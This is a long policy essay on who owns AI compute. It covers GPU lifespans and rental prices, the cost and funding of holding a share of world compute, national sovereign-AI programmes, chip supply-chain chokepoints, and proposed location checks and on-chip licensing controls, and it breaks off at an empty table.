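In Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (December 2025), Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, argues that the market for old chips can't justify five- or six-year lives. Nvidia claims that chips move from training to inference and then to less demanding work, with buyers at each stage. Kshirsagar thinks there are too few buyers for so many chips, and that each new generation arrives before the market has absorbed the last. Anyone who buys a used H100 also needs power, cooling and expertise, so the likely buyers are mostly the companies already selling them.

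Kshirsagar's main evidence was that H100 rents had fallen from over $8 an hour at their peak to $2.10, and that the older A100 rented for $1.35. He concluded that renters were paying little more than running costs, so they were getting the hardware almost free.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 rental contract rose by almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, and that some customers renewed two- or three-year-old leases at the original rate. Rents rose because demand for AI agents and open-weight models took up nearly all the spare capacity, while expensive memory chips raised the price of new servers and led some operators to delay or abandon construction. Most people in the industry had expected newer Blackwell chips to push H100 rents down.

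The table combines contract ranges from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the rates 정 took from the trading platform Ornn, and two October measures from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

| Date | H100 price per hour | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | One-year contracts |
| October–December 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | One-year contracts |
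| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | One-year contracts |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | One-year contracts |
| Early August 2026 | $2.69 | Ornn's cloud rate |
| 7 September 2026 | $3.28 | Ornn's cloud rate |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | Actual transactions |
| Mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | Advertised prices, median |

Prices from different measures aren't strictly comparable, as the two October figures show. SemiAnalysis's own composite index, which also includes cloud companies' posted prices, stayed near $2.80 all winter while contract prices climbed. But the contract series is internally consistent, and it clearly turned upwards.

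The rise didn't reach the oldest chips. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks posted prices at 75 providers. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median price for chips released from 2020 to 2023, including the H100 and A100, rose from $1.35 to $1.60, while the median for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. These figures are rough because the mix of listings changes monthly. They suggest that a chip could still hold its rental value at around six years old in a shortage, which fits the accountants' assumptions better than Kshirsagar expected.

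The shortage may already be ending. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic was handing back chips and that SpaceX had cut its rents for Blackwell chips by nearly 30%. American restrictions on Chinese companies' remote use of chips might free up more chips. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that some AI start-ups are also quietly trying to offload rented servers they don't need.

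There was reason to doubt that rents could keep climbing. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) points out that the price of AI output fell during 2026 while the price of renting chips rose. Usage surged, but growth in spending slowed sharply, especially among the companies that use AI the most. Developers can't keep paying more for chips indefinitely while charging less for what the chips produce.

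Kshirsagar was wrong about 2026 but could still be right about 2027. A chip's economic life depends on how scarce chips are, which nobody can forecast four years ahead. A cautious trust would save enough to replace its chips after three or four years, even though they may last longer.

### What a constant share costs

An owner who wants to keep the same share of a growing total has to buy that share of everything the world adds or replaces. The yearly bill, before electricity and staff, is:

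share × world AI capital spending = 1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion

Most of this pays for growth. One percent of the compute sold by the end of 2025 is 200,000 H100-equivalents. At 2.5-fold growth the owner needs 500,000 a year later, so it has to buy 300,000 more. Replacing a quarter of the original fleet adds only 50,000. (Brightman estimates that two-thirds of the large companies' spending is maintenance, but he seems to be counting the value that old hardware loses, which is much larger than the number of chips they actually remove.)

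Maintaining a constant 1% of the world's compute would cost $10 billion a year, 25 times the $400 million that New York's Empire AI has in total. A federation with 30%, large enough to bargain seriously, would need about $300 billion a year, or $37 for every person on Earth. The cost of a fixed share also rises as others spend more. Tully cites Bloomberg estimates that AI capital spending went from $250 billion in 2024 to $650 billion in 2026, which would have raised that cost 2.6-fold in two years.

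All this assumes that suppliers will sell to the owner, and at the price large companies pay. Retail rents for B300 chips are about 1.9 times wholesale rents. If small trusts paid a markup that large when buying hardware, the $10 billion would become $19 billion. Buying jointly would avoid most of the markup, but the trusts would then all depend on one purchasing office.

An owner can recover from missing a year of purchases if its funding resumes. Its share would drop from 1% to 0.4%, and it could return to 1% by buying about 1.4% of the compute added the next year. But it would have lost more than half its leverage in the meantime, and an opponent able to cause the gap could also choose its timing.

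### Where the money could come from

The obvious source of money is rent from the chips. At October's transaction price of $2.74 an hour, 200,000 H100-equivalents would bring in $4.8 billion a year if tenants took every hour. That is less than half the bill, although renting out machines bought during the year would add to the income. To collect rent, the owner also has to lease out the chips it wanted to control. SemiAnalysis finds that AI developers dominate the market for four- and five-year leases, which lenders like because they guarantee income. A five-year lease would outlast the frontier lifespan of most modern chips.

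Worse, a developer whose rent pays for the owners' next chips can threaten in turn not to renew, and in a glut it can easily find other machines. A trust that relied on rent would probably back down long before SpaceX did.

Income from a levy on new data centres would follow the cost of keeping a share of AI compute much more closely. If every government charged 1% on AI capital spending and gave the money to public owners, the income would equal the cost of a 1% share whether the industry grew or shrank. A country acting alone could charge only for what companies build there, and some companies would build elsewhere. Those paying the levy would also lobby against it every year, and a simple majority could repeal an ordinary law, so the levy would need stronger legal protection.

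An endowment doesn't need anyone's continuing consent. If a fund can safely spend 4% of its value each year, it needs $250 billion to pay for a 1% share at today's spending, and twice as much if that spending doubles. It could invest in AI and chip companies so that its wealth grew along with its costs, but it would then profit from the success of the firms it was supposed to restrain. To stop the payments, a government would have to confiscate the fund or dictate what its managers may buy. A market crash could do much of the same damage, though hardware would probably be cheaper afterwards.

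Annual appropriation is the easiest source of funding to start and to stop. Lawmakers can raise the amount when chips get expensive, and voters can see what they are paying for. But lawmakers can also stop the funding without repealing anything, as they did with CalCompute. If the owners are meant to restrain the same government that writes the budget, appropriation is close to useless as their only source of money.

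A levy backed by a reserve fund looks like the best of these options. The reserve would need to cover perhaps two years of purchases, to give the owners time to contest a funding cut in court or at an election.

### Land and shares don't need this

Spreading ownership of compute takes new money every year, because chips wear out and other owners can keep adding more. Land, the asset people usually have in mind when they talk about spreading ownership, can be redistributed once. A village that owns a tenth of the fields in a valley still owns a tenth a century later without having bought anything, because the fields don't wear out and nobody can add more.

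Industrial assets such as steel mills and railway tracks had accounting lives of 40 to 45 years, Tully notes. After the telecoms bust of 2001, buyers picked up fibre-optic cable cheaply and used it for decades, but Kshirsagar doubts that three-year-old AI chips would give new competitors a similar start. Data-centre buildings also outlast the equipment inside them. According to Digital Citizen, Microsoft is extending the assumed life of some data-centre and office buildings from 15 to 25 years.

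That makes the site and its power connection attractive for a town to own. Owning a building doesn't give a town control of the machines inside, as the Fluidstack leases showed, but the town could ask for part of its rent in compute, say 5% of whatever hardware the tenant has installed at the time. The tenant would then pay for the upgrades, though the town would still have to enforce the agreement against a much richer company.

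Someone who owns 1% of Google keeps an interest in 1% of its chips without having to buy replacements, because Google reinvests its profits. Google could dilute that interest by issuing new shares. This is still a serious argument for a public wealth fund over public hardware if the aim is income, but owning shares wouldn't let the public switch any hardware off.

### What an old fleet is still good for

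An owner who stops buying hardware loses leverage long before the hardware stops being useful. If the federation's 2 million H100-equivalents served people at the same rate as the town's cluster, they could answer everyday questions for about 800 million people. Three years later, they would make up 0.6% of the world's compute but could still serve nearly as many people, as long as most of the machines still worked. Better software might even improve the service. Ma reports Alpine Macro's view that it can make Nvidia's A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch.

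Older chips can also fine-tune existing models, generate images and process large batches of documents overnight. There is some second-hand demand for them. Compute Exchange, a trading platform, opened a market for used H100s and A100s in July 2026 and says requests have ranged from hundreds to tens of thousands of chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). A college that wants to serve more students could also buy used chips there, without paying for the newest generation.

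The limit is likely to come from the models, since H100s already struggle to run Kimi K3.

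## Spreading compute across countries

Keeping 1% of the world's compute costs around $10 billion a year, which hardly anyone except a government or a very large company could pay. National programmes are therefore the most realistic way to move a lot of hardware away from the hyperscalers. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Washington think tank CNAS, tracked 185 government-backed AI projects as of June 2026, and 59% of them involved data centres or other infrastructure. Such projects may make it harder for Washington or OpenAI to pressure a country, but they also give its own government a new means of power over the people who live there.

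### Checks abroad and checks at home

An external check limits what foreign governments and companies can do to a country, while a domestic check limits what the country's own government can do to its people. A national data centre can strengthen the external check and weaken the domestic one.

Nvidia argues for building AI infrastructure at home partly because locally run AI can be subject only to local law (Tarre, 2026, *Nvidia pitches national AI factories for governments*). A health ministry worried about American court orders would want that. But a newspaper investigating the ministry might be safer with a server abroad, which the local police can't raid. It would lose that protection if the government made everyone use the national cloud.

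The usual language of sovereignty tends to hide this conflict. *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* (Huynh, 2026) draws on political scientist Stephen Krasner, who showed that a state can have one kind of sovereignty and lack another. Ottoman rulers in the nineteenth century held full legal title to their territory while foreign creditors ran their customs revenue. "Westphalian" sovereignty means keeping outsiders from running a country's affairs, and "domestic" sovereignty means the state can enforce its own rules. Both are powers of the state, so a government could have a high degree of each while its citizens had no way to restrain it. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) quotes an earlier warning that governments may use digital sovereignty to "disguise ambitions to intensify control through digital means".

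Yew and colleagues also describe a very different use of the word. Since 1998, Indigenous nations in Canada have asserted rights to own, control, access and possess their data, against the claims of the federal government. For compute, the equivalent would be machines inside the country that the national government doesn't own and can't easily switch off, such as those owned by colleges or towns.

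### Three questions about a country's compute

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), ask how much AI compute a country has on its territory, and which countries the data centres' owners and the chip companies come from. They examined nine public cloud companies, three each from the United States, China and Europe, which together have about 70% of the world market. For each company, they recorded which AI chips customers could use in each "cloud region", a cluster of linked data centres.

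The census found 225 regions, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The 132 regions with AI chips were in just 33 countries. Twenty-four of those countries had chips suited to training, and the other nine had only chips better suited to inference. The United States had 26 of the AI regions, China had 22 and the EU had 27.

The EU looks level with the United States and China by territory but does much worse on ownership. American companies run 87 of the AI regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. At least 21 of the EU's 27 regions must therefore belong to non-European companies, and at least 61 of the 106 regions outside the United States must belong to American ones. Only the United States and China have AI chips from domestic suppliers, according to Voronoi's *The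 World's AI Compute Hubs*.

These results have a serious limitation. OECD's *The geography of AI compute* acknowledges that the method shows which chips a region offers but not how many. In an earlier census from October 2023, reported in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins counted 27 regions with AI chips in China and 22 in the United States. But eight of the world's nine regions with H100s, the best chips at the time, were American, and none was Chinese. The census also leaves out private sites such as Colossus and government supercomputers. So although it is good evidence of who depends on whom, it is a poor measure of how much compute each country has.

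*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a proposal published at Oxford, puts the United States at about 75% of global compute, China at 15% and the EU at 5%. The figures draw on Epoch AI's data on known clusters for May 2025. They describe a small sample, since a chart in the proposal gives the United States, China and the rest of the G7 about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in total, while chip makers had sold about 20 million by the end of that year.

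The newer shares in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% for the United States and about 10% for China, come from customs records and domestic production. They count compute by location and leave around 18% for everyone else. (Smuggling makes China's share especially uncertain.)

### Europe, India and the Gulf

The table compares the main national and regional programmes. Private companies own much of the hardware, even where governments pay for part of it.

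| Programme | Planned size | Owner | Chips | Operator | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI gigafactories | Up to seven sites, at least €4–5 billion each | Consortia led by private companies | American | The consortia | Choosing builders |
| IndiaAI Mission | About $1.1 billion, with some 38,000 chips by late 2025 | Mostly private Indian cloud companies | Mostly Nvidia | The same companies | Running |
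| Stargate UAE | 1 gigawatt | G42, an Abu Dhabi company, is building it | Nvidia | OpenAI and Oracle | First 200 megawatts due in 2026 |
| HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia | 18,000 Nvidia GB300s at first, several hundred thousand over five years | Saudi sovereign wealth fund | Mostly Nvidia | HUMAIN | Building in phases |

Foreign suppliers can limit a country's use of AI in several ways. A chip maker can refuse to sell more chips, in which case the installed ones keep working but the country's share of the world's compute can shrink. A cloud company can stop operating the machines, which could halt them within days. A developer can withdraw its model, leaving the country to find another to run on its machines.

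#### The EU's gigafactories

The EU defines a gigafactory as a site with 100,000 or more AI chips. Regulation 2026/150 lets the EU and its member states either help pay for the computing equipment or promise to buy time on it. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the call for bids uses the second option. Private consortia must finance the sites, and public authorities promise to buy computing time. The EU's commitment can't exceed 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and member states must at least match it.

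The EU hopes to raise more than €10 billion of public money and another €20 billion from private investors for AI gigafactories, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. But only about €1 billion was committed when the call opened in July, according to Stan (2026) in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, and a further €4 billion from the EU depends on its budget after 2027. The public share of a project can also be small. Portugal's bid for a site at Sines includes up to €200 million of Portuguese public money, which the EU's supercomputing body would match, according to the Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). Together, the two contributions equal 8% to 10% of the cost of a gigafactory.

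Investors seem hesitant to bid for AI gigafactories. By late October nobody had submitted a bid, and the European Commission moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids is weaker evidence of hesitancy than it sounds, because bidders often wait until the last week.

If American chip companies stopped selling to Europe, a finished gigafactory would keep running on the chips it had. Relying on a hyperscaler as a customer may be a bigger problem. The call allows hyperscalers to act as anchor customers, which rent a large block early and make the site commercially viable. They may keep operational autonomy over their block, and the site's sovereignty conditions may not apply to the services they run there. If Microsoft rented half a site and later left, Europeans could use the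 empty machines, but the consortium would have lost half its income. Open Future notes that bidders must plan to attract a wider range of customers over time, which would reduce this risk if those customers exist.

The design is a better domestic check than it looks. No government would own the machines, and they would be spread across several countries, so a government could seize only the site on its own soil.

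#### The IndiaAI Mission

India's government mostly subsidises the use of chips owned by private Indian companies. The subsidy lowers the rent for approved researchers, start-ups and public bodies. If OpenAI and Google withdrew from India, these chips could run models trained in India. Tarre reports that Nvidia's favourite example is Sarvam, an Indian company whose models and voice agents cover the country's 22 official languages and run on Nvidia chips in Indian data centres.

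The mission's chip count and budget are small for a country of about 1.45 billion people. If all 38,000 chips were H100s and served people as efficiently as the town cluster, which needed one H100-equivalent for every 410 residents, they could give a daily assistant to about 16 million people, or 1% of the population. The mission's whole budget is roughly a ninth of the cost of holding 1% of the world's compute for one year.

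Having several companies own the chips helps protect Indians from their own government. But the state decides who gets the subsidy, so it could quietly deny a critic the subsidy without seizing anything. It also wants more control over AI than it now has. Huynh describes how India required large platforms to screen automatically for illegal content, yet Instagram allegedly still ran paid adverts for child abuse material. The government could order Meta to remove the adverts, but it did not control the system that had let them through. If such systems ran on state-controlled compute, the government could much more easily enforce laws like this one and censor content.

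#### The Gulf

shanakaanslemperera, in *The Sovereign AI Stack*, describes Stargate UAE as a project of OpenAI, G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. At the roughly 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent that OpenAI's data centres use, a gigawatt would support around 900,000 H100-equivalents. That is one for every dozen people in the United Arab Emirates, compared with one for every 38,000 in India's programme, though much of the Emirati capacity would presumably serve users elsewhere.

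It is clearer who controls what in a smaller project that is already running. CNAS lists an Abu Dhabi government cloud with more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips and a $3.54 billion budget, which must cover a great deal besides chips. The emirate's government owns it, and Oracle operates it. If Oracle had to leave, the machines would stay in Abu Dhabi, and G42's cloud company, which supplies the infrastructure, might take over. But it would have to replace Oracle's software and staff, and Stargate UAE would also lose OpenAI's models. The Gulf states can afford replacements for nearly everything except the chips.

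The effects within the Gulf states are much worse. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, classes the Emirates as "not free". Saudi Arabia's crown prince launched HUMAIN as its chairman and also chairs the fund that owns it. Oracle says its cloud will help Abu Dhabi become the first fully "AI-native government" by 2027. A government that does its work with its own AI needs fewer officials, and officials are among the people who can slow a government down by refusing to cooperate. This compute may give the world another independent owner while leaving local people with less influence than before.

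CNAS also finds that the Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the money governments have disclosed for such projects, although the totals mix planned and actual spending. Compute is currently spreading only to a few rich countries.

### What the packages leave in foreign hands

Many governments try to gain independence in AI by buying packages that companies market for that purpose. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a study for Stanford's institute on human-centred AI, examined the main packages from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. They found that the packages give countries more control over data and local infrastructure, and sometimes give local developers their first access to AI chips. But they also found that the packages often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence" on the companies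 that sell them.

The last column of this table is an inference from how Meinhardt and colleagues describe each package.

| Package | Who runs it | What would probably survive the supplier's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler's cloud with extra data controls | The hyperscaler | The secrecy of the data, but not the service |
| Cloud run by a local partner, such as France's S3NS on Google technology | The local company | The service, until it needs software or parts it can't replace |
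| Cloud with no connection to the supplier's network | Vetted local staff | Most of the service, for longer |
| OpenAI for Countries | OpenAI and its partners | The data centre, if there is one, but not OpenAI's models |
| Nvidia "AI factory" | Often the national telephone company | The installed chips and any open-weight models |

A ministry that holds its own encryption keys can stop Microsoft from reading its files, but it still depends on Microsoft to keep the machines on. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight any order to suspend their European services in court. Meinhardt and colleagues take this as an admission that American law still applies to those services. A supplier can also leave for its own reasons. OpenAI has shelved Stargate UK, a data-centre project that Britain had counted on for its AI plans.

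Nvidia's proposal is closer to ownership. The company argues that each country should treat AI as an economic and security priority, train its workforce, use local data, support local AI companies and own its data centres. It says that an AI system in France's economy ministry cut document searches from two days to two minutes. That may well be true, but the ministry could presumably have saved a similar amount of time with a rented system, so the example is weak evidence for owning the hardware.

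Nvidia has an obvious interest in this advice. Government projects already bring it about $30 billion a year, and hyperscalers, its largest customers, are designing their own chips. Basu (2026), in *Nvidia's global power play*, adds that the smaller cloud companies that buy Nvidia's chips looked financially shaky when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, toured Europe in October. Nvidia has invested roughly $10 billion in Europe, some of it in potential customers. Basu concludes that countries racing for independence may come to rely more than ever on one American company.

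Still, Nvidia wants many buyers, which helps anyone trying to spread ownership of compute. It gains when a national telephone company buys chips that Microsoft might otherwise have owned, and those chips keep working even if Nvidia later turns hostile. The danger is that many owners depend on the same supplier. CNAS finds Nvidia chips in 45% of the infrastructure projects it tracks. Model projects can have a similar dependence. Of the 25 national model projects that disclose which open-weight model they started from, 14 used Meta's Llama, and Meta's newest model is closed.

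Some governments try to keep several suppliers instead of owning all their compute. Malaysia hosts data centres for both Amazon and Alibaba, so it has an alternative if either superpower threatens to cut it off. Huynh notes that data held there may therefore be subject to both American and Chinese law. Brookings (2026) recommends a broader version called "managed interdependence", in which countries map what they depend on and spread it among suppliers and allies. This is much cheaper than independence, but it works as a check on foreign powers only while the suppliers really compete, and it gives citizens no check on their own government.

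### Whether middle powers could build together

Abecassis and colleagues want countries other than the United States and China to develop advanced AI jointly. They argue that a country acting alone has to choose between dependency and weakness. If it adopts American or Chinese AI, the supplier can restrict service, copy sensitive data or withhold its best models. If it limits its use of that AI to stay independent, its economy and armed forces fall behind.

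They argue for pooling because developing a model has a fixed cost, which ten countries could share while each paid to serve its own users. They point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the two leaders, and they cite CERN and Airbus as precedents for building together.

The hardware for a large training run is within reach. With 100,000 H100s averaging a quarter of their peak speed, one gigafactory would need:

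- about three days for a model that took as much compute as Kimi K2.5
- about a month for one the size of GPT-5
- nearly eight months for one the size of Grok 4

Newer chips would be faster, but public authorities would have only part of each site's computing time, and experiments cost several times as much as final training runs.

Keeping up with the frontier looks much harder than the proposal suggests. Abecassis and colleagues projected that the leading cluster would cost $20.6 billion in 2028, but Epoch AI already puts a single one-gigawatt data centre at about $38 billion. In early 2026, Anthropic was spending around $9 billion a year on research compute alone. At that rate, the €30 billion in public and private money that the EU hopes to raise would last less than four years, and Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year. The partnership could still produce a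 good model some months behind the best if it concentrated on a few abilities, as the proposal recommends, or learned from other developers' published work.

The members would gain very little leverage from withholding compute. If every country except the United States and China switched off all the AI compute on its territory, the world would lose 18% of its total. With compute growing 2.5-fold a year, the United States and China would replace that in 2.6 months. American companies own much of the hardware in those other countries, so a more realistic loss is 9%, which would take about five weeks to replace.

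Pooling compute would help countries most by reducing what they lose if a supplier cuts them off. A country whose hospitals and tax offices run on OpenAI's models has to take a threat of withdrawal very seriously. If it could move those services to a jointly owned model, even one six months out of date, it could refuse a bad deal. *Programmable Sovereignty* similarly argues for a small amount of shared hardware, mainly pooled compute, that is enough to make dependence "reversible" without replacing everything.

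Open-weight models already offer some of this protection for free, and in early 2026 they were only about four months behind the best closed models. But Abecassis and colleagues argue that open-weight licences can restrict military use and that governments may stop developers from publishing the strongest models. A joint model would insure against these restrictions, though it will look like a waste of money to voters for as long as companies keep publishing open-weight models.

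The members would also have to stay together. By June 2026 OpenAI had 18 partnerships with individual countries, and it could offer a wavering member cheap access or a local data centre. A small country might reasonably accept, since its contribution would barely affect whether the joint model succeeded. If the partnership planned to publish the model, a country that left could still use it. Long-term funding commitments and reserving the newest version for members for a few months would help keep countries from leaving.

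Joint development could also provide a modest check on each member's own government. One government couldn't order a multinational laboratory to make the model favour its ruling party, because the other members would have to agree. But each government would run its own copies on its own machines, where it could retrain them as it liked. Citizens would still need independent owners of compute inside each country to restrain their own governments.

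### Countries with no AI data centres

More than 150 countries have no AI compute from the large public cloud companies. In the Oxford census, Brazil was the only country in South America that had any, and South Africa the only one in Africa. A World Bank report covers ordinary data centres that rent space to many customers. As of June 2025, low-income countries had less than 0.1% of these centres' capacity, and high-income countries had 77%.

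If the world divided its compute equally per person, Africa's roughly 1.5 billion people would hold about 3.7 million H100-equivalents, twice what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. TechRepublic's *Global Divide* cites a survey that found one institute at Harvard has more computing power than all African-owned AI facilities combined. Qhala, a Kenyan start-up that develops models in African languages, has to rent time on distant servers.

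The World Bank warns against concluding that every country should build its own data centres. Compute is easy to buy across borders, and a poor country with unreliable electricity could spend a lot on a data centre that costs more to use than one abroad. Renting often makes sense for getting AI to schools and clinics, but a country that rents has no compute to withhold as a check on power and is exposed to the supplier's government. The United States accounts for an estimated 87% of the world's cloud computing exports.

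Some of these countries have other things to trade. Iceland gave OpenAI language data in a partnership to preserve Icelandic, and countries with rare languages or cheap power might bargain similarly. Yew and colleagues compare today's deals with the concessions that once gave foreign companies control of oil land in the Middle East. They admit a large difference, since oil companies had to go where the oil was. An AI company can usually put its data centre in another country, so a host has less to bargain with than an oil state had.

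A shared regional facility is probably the best start. CNAS describes one that the University of Cape Town is developing with a grant of about $4.2 million. It is meant to serve 100 users in its first year and 300 by its third, across at least five African institutions. Universities would govern it locally, and African researchers could keep using it even if a foreign cloud company turned them away. However, it would put no pressure on OpenAI or any government.

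## Checking who controls the supply of chips

The universities behind the Cape Town cluster could run it as they liked, but when its chips wore out they would have to buy replacements from one of a few designers. Those designers depend on even fewer companies for memory, manufacturing and machine tools. A stage of the supply chain with so few suppliers is a chokepoint, and whoever controls it has some power over every owner who depends on it.

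### From the server back to the machines that print chips

Nvidia designed most of the AI chips now running, according to Epoch AI. Google and Amazon have mostly kept the chips they design and rented out time on them, though Google is starting to sell its chips to outside buyers such as Anthropic. A college that wants to own its hardware therefore has little choice beyond Nvidia and AMD. Huawei is the other large designer, but Epoch AI has no evidence that it sells many chips outside China.

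Each processor needs high-bandwidth memory, made of stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory on a shared base. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does most of this packaging and also makes the processors for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the finest circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them.

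The shares in this table are approximate and mostly date from 2025. The last column is a rough guess at how long a well-funded newcomer would need.

| Stage | Serious suppliers | Leader's share | Home government | Time for a new rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | Nvidia, over half of compute | United States; China for Huawei | 3–5 years, longer for the software |
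| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | SK Hynix, over half | South Korea; United States for Micron | 4–6 years |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with Intel, ASE and Amkor well behind | TSMC, a large majority | Taiwan | 2–4 years |
| Fabrication of the most advanced chips | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel well behind | TSMC, about 90% | Taiwan | 10 years or more |
| EUV lithography | ASML | 100% | Netherlands | 10–20 years |

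The long times at the bottom are based on the leaders' own histories. ASML shipped its first experimental EUV machines in 2006, and chip makers began using EUV for mass production around 2019. TSMC announced a factory in Arizona in May 2020 and took more than four years to reach volume production there, although it already knew how to make the chips.

American law covers much more of this chain than the table suggests. Under the "foreign direct product" rule, the US government claims authority over chips made abroad with American software or equipment, which includes nearly all advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) notes that the rule for AI chips still applies worldwide. ASML's machines also depend on light sources from its subsidiary in San Diego.

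Buying chips from several designers protects an owner less if one factory or government can stop them all. Suppose each of three designers has a one in ten chance of refusing to supply the owner in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that all three refuse is one in 1,000. If a single factory or government can stop all three, and has a one in ten chance of doing so, the chance of losing all three is at least one in ten.

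### Putting pressure on someone who already has chips

A supplier can't easily control the chips a college already has, but it can decide what the college gets next. Nvidia now reportedly asks neoclouds, the smaller cloud companies that rent out AI chips, for lists of their customers and each customer's needs before it allocates any chips, and can take chips back if the data centre meant for them runs late (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relaying a report by The Information). Teige (2026), in *Nvidia’s Grip on Nordic AI*, describes a data-centre project in northern Norway where Nvidia keeps a say over deliveries.

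Nvidia has ordinary business reasons for this. A chip in an unfinished building earns nothing, and in a shortage Nvidia would like to know which orders are real. But Nvidia might also move a trust to the back of the queue if the trust had just refused to serve one of its largest customers, and the trust would have trouble proving that this was the reason. A year without new chips would cut the trust's share of the world's compute by more than half.

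Withholding spare parts works much more slowly. Even at the exaggerated breakdown rate of 17% a year derived from Meta's training run, half of an abandoned fleet would still work after:

ln(0.5) ÷ ln(0.83) ≈ 3.7 years

Chip owners depend partly on Nvidia for software. If Nvidia stopped supporting a server, the programs already on it would keep running, but security flaws would go unrepaired and new models might run badly or not at all. Owners can refuse a suspicious update to the firmware, the low-level software inside the chip, but they can't write a replacement because Nvidia's chips accept only firmware that Nvidia has signed.

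Governments can attach conditions to chips that are already installed. In May 2026 the American export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued guidance on advanced chips for Chinese-owned firms abroad. The guidance doesn't require "bona fide operators" of data centres to stop using or servicing their chips, but that permission lasts "until further notice" (BIS, 2026). Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, notes that the guidance doesn't define a bona fide operator.

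### Location checks exist, but built-in off switches don't yet

Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that neoclouds outside the United States will have to run its free Fleet Intelligence software, to help combat smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software checks a chip's identity, condition and location. It covers just over 100,000 chips so far, and Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start. The tool is neither a satellite locator built into the chip nor a remote off switch, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026).

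One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A trusted server sends a message that only that chip can answer correctly. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

0.32 milliseconds × 200 kilometres per millisecond ÷ 2 = 32 kilometres

CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, expects location checks to be accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That would be enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or mainland China, but not always whether it is in a data centre in Singapore or one just across the strait. Dorsey argues in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) that such checks should be standard, and says that engineers have demonstrated them on H100s.

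Congress may soon require some form of checking. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. It cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42 to 0 in March, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would have accepted on-site audits, certificates from American companies or timed location checks, none of which disables a chip.

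The bill is now due to become part of the annual defence bill, along with two other export-control bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed for this on 3 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the three bills have a good chance of becoming law, but none had done so as of 4 December.

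Remote disabling is much further off. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the readiness of 20 proposed hardware controls and finds that metering and enforcement inside the chip are among the least mature. One design spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each of which keeps essential circuits from working until it receives a valid licence. The licence grants a usage allowance that falls with each calculation. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors, so space isn't the obstacle, but nobody has published a working prototype.

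Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that wide deployment would take four more years. If work started now, metering would be widely deployed between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The H100's existing operation counters would be a cheaper starting point, but they are meant for debugging and an owner could tamper with them.

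The same circuits could protect owners or restrain them, depending on who signs the licences. Requiring signatures from 900 of 1,000 owners would make seizing the chips unattractive. If Nvidia or the Commerce Department signed the licences instead, it could stop machines it didn't own by refusing to sign. Owners can't add the circuits themselves, so even an off switch they control depends on a chip designer being willing to build it.

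| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on installed machines |
|---|---|---|
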